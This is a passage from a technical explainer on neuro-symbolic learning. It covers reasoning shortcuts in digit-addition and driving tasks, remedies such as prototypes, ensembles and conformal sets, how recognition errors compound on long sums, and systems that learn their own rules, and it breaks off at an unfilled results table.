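A researcher who trained on pairs and tested on lengths of 4, 20 and 100 would report perfect transfer to sequences fifty times as long, but the model would get every sequence of three images wrong. Testing on a length of 1,000 wouldn't reveal the error, because 1,000 is also even. A single odd-length sequence in the training set would rule out the swapped grounding, since the correct and swapped groundings disagree on every odd-length sequence. This fits a result by Marconato and colleagues for three images. If the same network reads each image separately, two labelled combinations are enough to fix both symbols: one with three 0s, and one with two 0s and a 1.

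### Why standard MNIST addition is safe

The standard task has no such gap, because its training set contains all 100 pairs of digits, including each digit paired with itself. The same network reads both images, so it has to give two 4s the same value, and only 4 gives 8 when added to itself. The ten doubles therefore fix the values of all ten digits. DeepProbLog's successful transfer in the previous section had these favourable conditions.

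Reading the images separately is essential to the argument. A network that takes both images at once and outputs two digits is free to read a 3 and a 5 as 5 and 3, 1 and 7 or 0 and 8. Nine pairs add up to 8, and the network can assign any of the nine to each of them, which gives 9⁹ possibilities for this sum alone. Marconato and colleagues multiply the corresponding numbers for all 19 sums:

number of groundings that fit = Π mₛ^mₛ, where mₛ is the number of pairs with the sum s.

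This comes to about 5 × 10⁷⁸, although the training set contains every pair.

They also tested the difference in practice by training networks for each system until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then counting how many had taken a shortcut. When the networks read both images together, 96.7% took a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. None did with any of the three systems when they read the images separately. In the three-image parity task, shortcuts again appeared in all the models that read the images together and in none of those that read them separately.

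Many real inputs can't be cut into pieces in this way. The car that stops for red lights and pedestrians receives a whole street scene. With only those two symbols, there are four possible situations, and the car has to stop in three of them. The network can confuse those three with one another in any way without changing the answer, so 3³ = 27 groundings fit the training data and only one is correct. In one of the other 26, the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, which becomes dangerous once the network is reused in an ambulance that may ignore red lights.

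Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving videos. The network outputs 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as a clear road or an obstacle on the left, and rules derive which of four actions are allowed. The number of groundings that fit has more than 900 digits. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections, was 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the symbols. Ordinary recognition errors could also explain a low symbol score on real images, but the score rose to 60.5 when the researchers trained the network on symbol labels as well. The images therefore contained information that training on actions alone had failed to use.

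### Inside and outside the training combinations

MNIST-EvenOdd is older than MNIST-Half and uses all ten digits, but each training pair consists of two even digits or two odd ones:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12,

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12.

Counting both orders, that is 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Suppose the network reads a 4 as t. To get the sums right, it must then read a 6 as 10 − t, an 8 as 12 − t, a 0 as t − 4 and a 2 as t − 2. All five readings are digits only if t is from 4 to 9, so the even digits can be read in six ways. The odd digits can also be read in six ways, by the same reasoning with the 9 in place of the 4. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 groundings, of which 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give 49, which would need seven readings for each half, but the equations allow only six when every reading has to be a digit.

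One of the 35 swaps each digit below 5 with the digit 5 above it, so 0 changes places with 5 and 4 with 9. Every training pair contains one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or more, so the two errors cancel and the sum is correct. The errors also cancel in 34 of the 84 unseen pairs, but in the other 50 the sum is wrong by 10.

The table shows the results of Marconato and colleagues' 2024 experiments on new images, as percentages. The "seen" columns cover pairs that appeared in training, and the "unseen" columns cover all other pairs.

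| Task | System | Sums, seen pairs | Symbols, seen pairs | Sums, unseen pairs | Symbols, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98 | 43 | 6 | 39 |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic loss | 99 | 43 | 1 | 39 |
| MNIST-Half | Logic Tensor Networks | 98 | 42 | 6 | 39 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 71 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 97 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 28 | 10 | 9 |

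On the seen pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd, two of the systems read only 1% of the digits correctly. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so these systems were systematically wrong. The semantic loss did worst on unseen pairs because this version predicts the sum with an extra neural layer, which can learn to output only the sums it was shown.

Shortcuts don't explain everything in the lower half of the table. A complete shortcut would get all the seen sums right, but DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks got only about 70%. Their training had stalled at a grounding that fits most of the sums, which is an optimisation failure in addition to the ambiguity. The MNIST-Half results are cleaner evidence, because accuracy on the seen sums was nearly perfect and the other three columns match the theorem's prediction.

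### Checking the training set and adding tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, includes a program that can check before training whether a task leaves room for shortcuts. Given the rules in logical form, it counts the groundings with automated reasoning tools. If there is more than one, the easiest remedy is often to add another combination of symbols to the training data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, adding the pair 0 + 1 = 1 would eliminate all 35 shortcuts. A poorly chosen pair helps much less, and adding 4 + 9 = 13 instead would leave six groundings. This remedy only works if someone can collect the missing combination, and in driving data, for example, the informative cases may be rare or dangerous.

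Another option is to train on several tasks that use the same symbols, so that a grounding has to give the right answer on all of them. Marconato and colleagues tested this with the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). A network trained only on the sums (1, 2 and 4) can read the digits correctly, or it can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. A network trained only on the products (0, 0 and 3) can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as anything. Only the correct reading satisfies both sets of labels.

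| Trained to predict | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The table gives F1 scores for the symbols. Training on a second task is the most convincing of the remedies that need no symbol labels, but it requires a second label for every example, and the second task must have different ambiguities from the first. For example, two tasks that both treat pedestrians and red lights alike would not help the model tell them apart.

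### Labelling a few symbols

Labelling the symbols themselves addresses the problem directly. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the readings of 4 and 9 determine all the others, so labels for those two digits should be enough. Marconato and colleagues tried this, together with two remedies that need no extra labels.

One remedy is a reconstruction penalty. A second network has to redraw the image from the symbol and a description of the handwriting style, and the loss increases with the difference between the drawing and the original. If the perception network reads both 2 and 4 as 3, the symbol doesn't determine which one to draw. In theory, the penalty rules out every grounding that merges two digits, including both shortcuts in MNIST-Half. In MNIST-EvenOdd it would rule out 34 of the 35 shortcuts. The remaining one shifts every digit by 5, which keeps all ten distinct.

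The other remedy is an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often. Manhaeve and colleagues used a similar term to stop their network from classifying every image as 0. The penalty can do harm when some symbols are rarer than others.

The next table shows the F1 scores for the symbols on MNIST-EvenOdd, averaged over ten runs.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
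|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction penalty | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 21.5 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 98.6 | 41.5 |
| All three | 96.2 | 98.5 | 47.2 |

No single remedy worked, including the labels that were sufficient in theory. DeepProbLog failed to read even the 4s and 9s, for which it had labels. The theorem describes the groundings that minimise the total loss, but gradual training can get stuck before it reaches them. The tuning may also have contributed. The researchers chose the main settings by accuracy on the sums, which a shortcut doesn't reduce, and they gave the labels very little weight for Logic Tensor Networks because a higher weight interfered with the rest of the training. The extra terms can also reduce accuracy on the sums. With the reconstruction penalty, Logic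 Tensor Networks' score on the sums fell from 98.1 to 76.3.

On the driving data, labels for the symbols raised DeepProbLog's symbol score by 21 points but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since somebody has to answer up to 21 questions about each frame.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, argue that ordinary networks make poor use of a few labels. Each labelled image affects training only through the network's error on that image. The thousands of unlabelled images affect it only through the rule, which a shortcut can satisfy as well as the correct meanings can, so they can outweigh the labelled ones.

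Their alternative is to classify images by similarity. The network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype for the digit 3 is the average of the points for the labelled 3s. An unlabelled image gets a probability for each digit that depends on its distance to that digit's prototype:

P(digit = c) = exp(−dist(z, p_c)²) / Σ exp(−dist(z, p_k)²), over all digits k,

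where z is the point for the image and p_c the prototype for c. During training, the rule still pulls z towards digits that would give the right sum, but the strength of the pull now also depends on how close z already is to each prototype. An unlabelled 4 that lies near the labelled 4 is therefore more likely to end up as a 4 than as some other digit that satisfies the sum.

With one labelled example for each symbol, this raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a puzzle about patterns in the shapes and colours of simple figures. MNIST-EvenOdd needed only ten labelled images, far fewer than the whole training set.

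If a symbol has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones. This lets the system run but gives no information about what the symbol means, so only the rule and the other labels can help fix its meaning. The theoretical count also assumes that images of the same symbol form a distinct cluster, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but much less so for a symbol like "the road is clear". The method also needs a list of symbols in advance and a person who can recognise each one.

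### Ensembles that flag doubt

The BEARS method aims to make a model uncertain about the symbols whose meanings the training data do not determine, so that users know which ones not to rely on. It does not try to find the correct grounding.

A single network is bad at spreading probability across shortcuts, as MNIST-Half shows. Suppose the network reads a 2 as 3 (shortcut A) or 4 (shortcut B) with equal probability, and a 3 as 2 (shortcut A) or 1 (shortcut B). Because it reads the images independently, it will sometimes combine the 3 from shortcut A with the 1 from shortcut B and get 4. The correct sum of 5 then has a probability of only one half. Training penalises this, so the network settles on one shortcut and becomes confident in it.

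BEARS instead trains several networks one after another. Each has to give the right sums and is also rewarded for disagreeing with the earlier networks about the symbols. The final model averages their symbol probabilities. Each network can be confident in one complete grounding, and the average is uncertain only where the groundings differ.

Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNIST-Half, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's calibration error for the symbols from 69% to 37% on seen pairs, and from 87% to 38% on unseen ones. Uncertainty was low for the 0s, whose meaning the data determine, and high for the ambiguous digits. But accuracy on the unseen sums stayed at 6%. The method therefore doesn't produce transfer, though its uncertainty estimates can show when transfer is likely to fail.

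The warning can also help choose which examples to label. An experiment with pictures of coloured shapes started with ten labelled red squares, then added labels where the model was least certain. With BEARS, symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 labels. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, the same as with randomly chosen labels, because its confidence did not indicate where it was wrong.

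Training an ensemble takes more computation. The experiments used 5 networks for the digits and shapes and 20 for the driving data, and each batch took almost seven times as long for the last of five networks as for an ordinary one. An ensemble can also be confident and wrong if all its members learn the same shortcut, which happened in the experiments when the reward for disagreement was too small.

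### Sets of possible answers

The newest approach gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate batch of labelled examples to determine how many candidates a set needs. If the user asks for 90% coverage, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the network is flawed.

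The CoCoCo method builds one set of candidates for the symbols and another for the final answer, then uses the rule to remove candidates that don't fit. Suppose the set for the sum contains 10 and 13, and the set for the digits contains the pairs (4, 6), (4, 7) and (6, 7). The pair (4, 7) adds up to 11, which is not in the set of sums, so the method removes that pair. It also removes any sum that none of the candidate pairs can produce. The researchers prove that one round of this is enough to make the two sets consistent.

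This makes a shortcut visible but doesn't repair it. A network that confidently classifies every 2 as a 3 gives the true digit almost no probability. To reach 90% coverage on such digits, the set has to include readings to which the network gives almost no probability, so it becomes very large. The method needs some examples with symbol labels, which weak supervision was meant to avoid, but only for calibration and not for the whole training set.

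The guarantee holds for test cases of the same kind as the calibration examples. Calibrating on short sums from the training combinations therefore guarantees nothing about unseen pairs or longer numbers. Even when the images are of the same kind, length makes the guarantee harder to keep. The basic version of the method divides the permitted error among the symbols. For 90% coverage of two digits together, each digit's set may miss the right answer 5% of the time, but for twenty digits it may miss only 0.5%, so the sets have to grow. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this division by using a different statistical measure, the e-value, which also lets the user limit the size of the sets.

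## How recognition errors add up on longer inputs

Even a perception network that has learned the right meaning of every symbol misreads some images. The accuracy a model loses on long inputs depends on how often this happens and whether the rules can expose the mistake.

### The formula

Suppose the network reads any one image correctly with probability q, and its mistakes on different images are independent. Adding two N-digit numbers requires 2N readings. The first two are both right with probability q × q, a third image multiplies this by q again, and so on up to the last image:

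P(all 2N readings correct) = q^(2N).

With exact rules, this is also roughly the probability that the whole answer is right. The table shows it in per cent.

| Digits in each number | Images to read | q = 98.5% | q = 99% | q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 94.1 | 96.1 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 88.6 | 92.3 | 99.2 |
| 15 | 30 | 63.5 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 13.5 |

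When q is close to 1, q^(2N) is almost equal to e^(−m), where m = 2N × (1 − q) is the expected number of misreadings. A network with q = 99.9% makes two misreadings on average in a pair of 1,000-digit numbers, so its chance of reading every digit correctly is about e^(−2), or 13.5%. Halving the error rate therefore allows numbers twice as long at the same accuracy.

By the same formula, getting 90% of 1,000-digit sums right requires q to be 0.9^(1/2000), or about 0.99995, which is one misreading in roughly 19,000 images. The MNIST test set has only 10,000 images, so a network this good would often make no mistakes on it, and the test set is too small to distinguish it from a network several times worse.

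DeepProbLog's transfer result roughly fits the formula. Squaring its 97.2% on single-digit sums predicts 94.5% for two-digit sums, close to the measured 93.4%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula describes a model that picks the most probable digit for each image and then applies the rule once. The system in *A-NeSI* (2022), which uses an approximation to train on long sums, computes its answers this way.

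The standard test is built so that independence holds. According to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), there is no standard dataset for long sums, so researchers generate one by shuffling the MNIST images and dividing them into 2N equal piles, where N is the number of digits in each number. Each sum takes one image from every pile, and no image occurs twice. The 10,000 test images yield 333 sums of 15-digit numbers but only five sums of 1,000-digit numbers, so a score at 1,000 digits could only be a multiple of 20%.

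In practice, one person usually writes all the digits in a sum and one camera photographs them, so misreadings cluster in the same sums. Suppose the network reads half of all writers perfectly and the other half with 97% accuracy. The average q is 98.5%, but the model gets 70% of 15-digit sums right, instead of the 63.5% it would get if the errors were spread evenly, and 50% of 1,000-digit sums instead of almost none. For a given average q, clustering always raises the share of fully correct answers, but the model gets almost no long sums right for people with unusual handwriting.

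The network must also read the digits of a long number as well as those of a short one. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports that when A-NeSI's method was tested on MNIST sums of up to 15 digits, the perception network's accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer. If image quality drops, accuracy falls more on longer sums. A drop in q from 99% to 97%, perhaps from visual noise, lowers accuracy on single-digit sums by 4 points, from 98% to 94%, and on 15-digit sums by 34 points, from 74% to 40%.

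Random errors that cancel add almost nothing to these figures. With q = 98.5%, a network misreads both digits in a given column 0.02% of the time. Over 15 columns, this happens in at least one column in about 0.3% of sums, and only some of those pairs of errors cancel.

### Whole answers and single digits

There are two common ways to score long sums. Whole-answer accuracy is the share of sums with every digit right. Per-digit accuracy is the average share of correct digits in each answer, so 12344 scores 80% when the right answer is 12345.

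Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Transfer Learning for Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, reported both for three models trained on numbers of at most two digits. One was a recurrent network without rules. The other two were versions of Deep Symbolic Learning, a system that learns its addition rules along with its symbols, which the next section describes. One version trained on one-digit sums and then two-digit sums, and the other started from a partly trained perception network.

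| Model | Whole answer, 15 digits | Per digit, 15 digits | Whole answer, 1,000 digits | Per digit, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 18.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, trained in stages | 64.1 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 96.5 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, pretrained | 74.2 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Per-digit accuracy hardly changes with length because each digit of the answer depends mainly on the two images in its column. If q is 99%, a column is correct about 98% of the time whether the number has 15 digits or 1,000. But the pretrained system's per-digit accuracy of 97.7% still leaves about 23 wrong digits in a 1,000-digit answer, so none of its answers at that length was a correct sum.

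High per-digit accuracy can also hide a faulty rule. An adder could read every digit correctly but ignore any carry into a column when working out the carry out of it. It would then get a digit wrong only when the column to the right adds up to 9 and receives a carry. In long random numbers, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten and receives a carry half the time, so the adder gets 95% of digits right. This is close to the 97% expected from an adder with the correct rule and q = 98.5%, but at 15 digits the faulty adder gets only 51% of whole answers right.

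A claim of length generalisation should therefore rest on whole-answer accuracy, since a sum with 23 wrong digits is still wrong. This score is most informative when compared with q^(2N) for the same network, because the comparison separates misreading from faulty addition. The recurrent network got 92.9% of two-digit sums right. If misread images caused all its errors, it should have got about 58% of 15-digit sums right, because those have 7.5 times as many images and 0.929^7.5 is 0.58. It got 18.9%, so most of the loss came from the addition. The same calculation for the pretrained version of Deep Symbolic Learning predicts 70%, and it got 74.2%, so there is no sign of faulty addition.

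At 1,000 digits, all three models score zero on whole-answer accuracy, so that measure can no longer distinguish them. Per-digit accuracy is useful supporting evidence at this length, where the recurrent network made more than four times as many digit mistakes as the pretrained system.

### When the rules can repair a misreading

A misread digit cannot be detected from the rules of addition, because every string of digits is a valid number. If the network reads 384 as 884, the program adds 884 without any contradiction. During training, the label for the sum rules out some readings, but on a new problem the sum is what the model has to find. Some everyday numbers do have a built-in constraint. For example, a credit card number ends in a check digit, chosen so that changing any one digit makes the number invalid.

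Sudoku has far stronger constraints. Each row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each, and fewer than one in 10^55 of the ways to fill the 81 cells satisfies these rules. A misread clue therefore usually leads to a contradiction, such as two 8s in one row.

In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020) measured how much this helps on 3,000 Sudoku grids whose given digits were MNIST images, 36.2 per grid on average. They trained a digit classifier on labelled images and gave its results to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules. In the simplest version, the solver received only the most probable digit for each image.

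The classifier read 94.75% of the images correctly, and the solver completed 14.67% of the grids. The compounding formula predicts 14.2% (0.9475^36.2). A better classifier, trained with a much higher learning rate, read 99.384% of the images correctly, and the solver completed 80.1% of the grids against a predicted 80.0%. The weaker classifier's readings allowed no solution in 84.43% of the grids. The rules therefore made almost every failure detectable, but the solver had no way to identify which reading to change.

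In the second version, the solver received the probabilities of all nine digits for each image and searched for the most probable set of readings that obeyed the rules. Suppose the network gives one image a probability of 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 3, and gives another image in the same row a probability of 0.99 for an 8. The row can't contain two 8s. Reading the first image as a 3 and the second as an 8 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396. Reading the first as an 8 and the second as another digit has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so the solver reads the first image as a 3.

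A third version also used the fact that a proper Sudoku has only one solution. If the chosen readings allowed a second solution, the solver rejected them and tried the next most probable set.

| Solver receives | Images read correctly, weaker classifier | Grids solved, weaker classifier | Grids solved, better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit only | 94.75 | 14.67 | 80.1 |
| All nine probabilities | 99.69 | 92.33 | 99.5 |
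| All nine, and only unique solutions | 99.72 | 92.93 | 99.6 |

The weaker classifier with repair solved more grids than the better classifier without it. Most of the gain came from the first few alternatives. The solver completed 55% of the grids when it could choose between the two most probable digits for each image, and 86% when it could choose among the top four. Lower-ranked digits still helped in a few cases. In 42 cells of correctly solved grids, the right digit was one of the two that the classifier had ranked lowest.

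Repairing recognition errors depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are, as well as on its top choice. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a wrong reading with too high a probability is hard to overturn. When Mulamba and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to match how often the classifier was actually right, the share of solved grids rose from 92.9% to 94.3%, but the search took about 0.8 seconds per grid instead of 0.01.

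Other systems correct far fewer recognition errors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, trained a system to read digits while learning the rules of Sudoku, without labels for the given digits. It read every given digit correctly in 95.5% of the grids and solved 95.9%, so the solver made up for misreadings in only a few grids.

Recognition errors add up only when harder problems contain more to read, though, and a harder Sudoku puzzle can contain fewer images. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) treats puzzles with fewer given digits as harder, down to 17, the fewest that can determine a single solution. Li and colleagues trained their system on grids with 31 to 42 given digits and tested it on grids with 17 to 34. It solved 95.2% of the test grids, slightly more than the 94.4% it solved after training on the harder grids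 directly.

### What better perception buys

The rules of addition can't correct a misread image, so the only remedy is to read each image more accurately. Daniele and colleagues do this without additional labels. They first train an ordinary neural network on the final task, such as predicting the sum of the digits in two images. The network converts each image into a list of 84 numbers and computes the sum from the two lists without using rules. They then copy the part that processes the images into the neuro-symbolic model and freeze it, so the second stage of training only has to learn which symbol each list represents. The idea is that a network without rules can learn useful features of the images even if it never learns to add properly.

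Most systems already read single MNIST digits almost perfectly and had little room to improve. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose from 97.2% to 97.6%. The accuracy of Iterative Local Refinement, a fuzzy-logic system that often got stuck in training, rose from 74.0% to 96.2%.

The gains were much larger on photographs. In the CIFARSum task, images of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the model again receives only the sum. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

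| System | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 31.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 63.7 | 90.6 |
| NeurASP | 7.2 | 82.0 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 8.4 | 81.6 |
| Iterative Local Refinement | 32.6 | 69.3 |

DeepStochLog and NeurASP are also logic programming systems with neural parts. Their gains make the task feasible, but not yet for long numbers. At 90.6% accuracy per column, the best system in the table would get about 23% of 15-digit sums right (0.906^15).

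Pretraining also explains the difference in accuracy between the two versions of Deep Symbolic Learning above. It raised whole-answer accuracy at 15 digits from 64.1% to 74.2%, which corresponds to a rise in q, the accuracy per image, from about 98.5% to 99.0%. That gain was still far too small to produce reliable answers at 1,000 digits.

A developer can start from a large model already trained on millions of pictures, instead of training on the final task first. In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLIP, a model pretrained on images with accompanying text. They used labelled images and questions such as "which digit is this?", then passed the model's answers to logical rules. Every fine-tuning image needs a label, so this is not weak supervision, but the method needs few labelled images.

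With 100 labelled digits, BLIP read 92.2% of the MNIST test images correctly, and with 1,000 it read 97.5%. The best published result that Cunnington and colleagues cite is 99.87%, from a network that could use all 60,000 labels. On plain digits, then, the pretrained model needed far fewer labels but was less accurate than a specialised classifier. Cunnington and colleagues tested only sums of single digits, but the formula predicts accuracy on longer sums. For two 15-digit numbers, a q of 97.5% would give the right sum 47% of the time, and a q of 99.87% would give it 96% of the time. For two 1,000-digit numbers, even the 99.87% classifier would get only about 7% of sums right.

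BLIP did better on playing cards, in a task where each of ten players lays a card and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. After fine-tuning on one image of each of the 52 cards, BLIP identified 98.3% of the cards in a standard deck, and after 520 images it identified all 1,040 test cards. Even a perfect score on 1,040 images is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. An error rate that high would hardly matter for ten cards, but it would introduce mistakes into almost every calculation that depended on 2,000 cards.

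The card game also tolerates some misreadings, because a card in another suit can't win, so its rank doesn't matter. The effect is clearer in CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to ten objects, each of which must be assigned to one of three classes. After fine-tuning on 9,000 scenes, BLIP identified every object and all its properties in only 41% of the test scenes, yet the full system classified 86% of them correctly. A scene's class depends on only a few objects, so a mistake about any of the others usually doesn't change the result. Addition is one of the strictest tests of the premise about reading, because every digit affects the sum.

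## When the rules have to be learned as well

The rule in DeepProbLog's addition program holds for numbers of any length because a person wrote it from the definition of addition. A system that learns its rules from short examples may learn ones that fit short sums but fail on long ones. For instance, an adder trained only on single-digit sums has never had to add a carry from the column to the right, so its training data don't determine how it will handle one.

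### Programs with gaps

The easiest version of the problem is a program that is complete except for one step. *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016) uses Forth, a programming language whose programs keep their values in a stack and work mostly on the top few. A programmer writes the program but leaves slots, each filled by a small neural network. Training uses only the program's inputs and final outputs. To make this possible, the interpreter works with mixtures instead of definite values, so a memory cell can hold "70% a 3 and 30% a 5". Every step then consists of additions and multiplications, so the training algorithm can trace an error in the output back to the networks in the slots. At test time, the interpreter rounds each memory cell to a definite value.

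In the addition program, the written part goes through the columns from right to left and stops when none are left. The slot receives two digits and a carry, and must return a digit of the answer and the next carry. The sorting program contains the loops of bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. In one version the network has to learn only to compare two numbers, and in another it also has to learn how to rearrange them. The inputs were digits, not images, so these experiments test rule learning without the risk of misread inputs.

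The DeepProbLog team at KU Leuven tested its own system on the same tasks. It wrote the loops as logical rules and filled the gaps with neural predicates, one each for the digit of the answer, the carry and the decision to swap. In the table of sorting results, each cell gives the score on lists of 8 numbers, then the score on lists of 64. For differentiable Forth and the recurrent network, the score is the percentage of positions with the right number.

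| System | Trained on lists of 2 | Trained on lists of 3 | Trained on lists of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without a program | 26.2 / 13.3 | 29.2 / 13.6 | 39.1 / 15.9 |
| Differentiable Forth, comparison and rearrangement missing | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 19.8 / 7.8 |
| Differentiable Forth, only comparison missing | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 49.2 / 20.7 |
| DeepProbLog, decision to swap missing | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

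In the addition task, length counts the digits of both numbers, so a test of length 64 adds two 32-digit numbers. DeepProbLog and the more complete Forth program got every digit right at that length after training on single-digit sums. A less complete Forth program, in which the network writes directly to memory, got 99.5% of digits right after the same training and 100% after training on two-digit sums. The recurrent network trained on sums of length 8 got 99.8% of digits right at that length but only 13.3% at length 64, not far above guessing.

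The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the networks have few possible inputs to learn. A column of an addition consists of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. Even the single-digit training examples can include all of them, because each example comes with an incoming carry. Once the network is right on all 200, the program adds numbers of any length correctly, because every column, starting from the rightmost, passes the right carry to the next. The decision to swap has 100 possible inputs, one for each pair of digits. In both tasks, a longer problem only means using the same network more often on inputs it already handles correctly.

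Differentiable Forth's failure on lists of 4 fits this explanation because training itself failed. Sorting four numbers takes the interpreter 120 steps, and tracing errors back through that many steps made training unstable. When trained on lists of 2 or 3, the same program learned a comparison that sorted 64 numbers perfectly. DeepProbLog trained successfully on lists of 5 and 6, although its training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of 2 to 245 seconds for lists of 6.

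### A table learned together with the symbols

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) has no arithmetic built in. It represents the rule as a table with a row for each symbol the first image could show, a column for each symbol the second could show, and an answer in each cell. For sums of single digits, the table has 100 cells, each with 19 possible answers. The system learns the contents of the cells while learning to read the images, and the only labels it receives are the sums.

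The system makes a definite choice in both parts. The perception network gives each of the ten symbols a confidence, and the system picks the symbol with the highest. Each cell of the table has a confidence for each of the 19 answers, and the system again picks the highest. During training it sometimes picks at random instead, so it can try combinations it would otherwise never reach.

A definite choice gives the training algorithm nothing to follow, because a tiny change in the confidences usually leaves the choice as it was. Daniele and colleagues therefore train the confidence of the answer, which they set equal to the lowest confidence among the choices behind it:

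confidence = min(confidence in symbol 1, confidence in symbol 2, confidence in the table cell).

The loss is −log(confidence) if the answer is right and −log(1 − confidence) if it is wrong. Suppose the network reads the first image as a 3 with confidence 0.9 and the second as a 5 with confidence 0.6, and the cell for 3 and 5 contains an 8 with confidence 0.7. The model answers 8 with confidence 0.6, the minimum of the three. If the label is 8, the loss is 0.51 and training raises the 0.6. If the label is 9, the loss is 0.92 and training lowers it. Each example adjusts only the least confident choice, because the other confidences don't affect the minimum. That choice isn't always the mistaken one, so the method relies on many examples to even out updates to the wrong choice.

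DeepProbLog's sum over explanations would not work here, because without the rule nobody can list the pairs of digits that give the right sum.

The symbols in this system have no fixed meanings. In one run, the network's first symbol stood for 4 and its second for 7, and the table correctly had 11 in the cell for that pair. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match ten symbols to ten digits, and all of them give the same answers as long as the network and the table use the same one. The matching causes trouble only when a person wants to write a new rule for the trained network, because they must first find out which digit each symbol stands for.

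The system got 98.8% of single-digit sums right, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog, which was given the rule. A version with a separate network for each image and 20 symbols instead of 10 still got 97.9%, so the designers need to know only an upper limit on the number of symbols.

### Subtraction, parity and carries

To test whether the learned symbols could serve a new task, Daniele and colleagues kept the network from the addition task, replaced the table with an empty one, and trained the system to subtract. They call this one-shot transfer because training used one example for each pair of digits, 100 in all. Accuracy was 98.1%, about what we would expect from a network that misreads one digit in a hundred. The system needed an example for every pair because it learns each cell of the table separately, so an example showing that 8 − 3 is 5 does not help it fill the cell for 7 − 2.

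For longer inputs, the system uses the same table repeatedly. In the parity task, which asks whether a row of images contains an odd or even number of 1s, a two-by-two table combines the current image's symbol with the result so far. The system trained on rows of 4 images, with a label only for the final answer, and got 98.7% right on rows of 20. That is strong evidence that the table works for more steps than in training. But 4 and 20 are both even, so this score can't rule out the swapped reading described earlier. A test on rows of 19 or 21 images would have exposed it.

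Adding longer numbers requires a memory for the carry. The system has two 10 × 10 × 2 tables, both indexed by the two current digits and the current carry. One gives the digit to write and the other gives the next carry. The carry has two possible symbols, and the system has to learn what they stand for. The designers also add a zero in front of each number to leave a column for a final carry.

Training took place in two stages. The first used only single digits without the extra zero, which reduces the task to finding the last digit of the sum. The second used two-digit numbers with the extra zero. Two digits are the shortest length that covers the whole rule, because the left-hand column can then contain any pair of digits, with or without a carry. In single-digit sums no column ever receives a carry, so half of the 200 cells in each table go unused.

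The table compares the results with the accuracy we should expect if misread images were the only source of error. The perception network read 98.5% of single images correctly, so the expected accuracy is 0.985^(2N) for numbers with N digits. All figures are percentages.

| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 15 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
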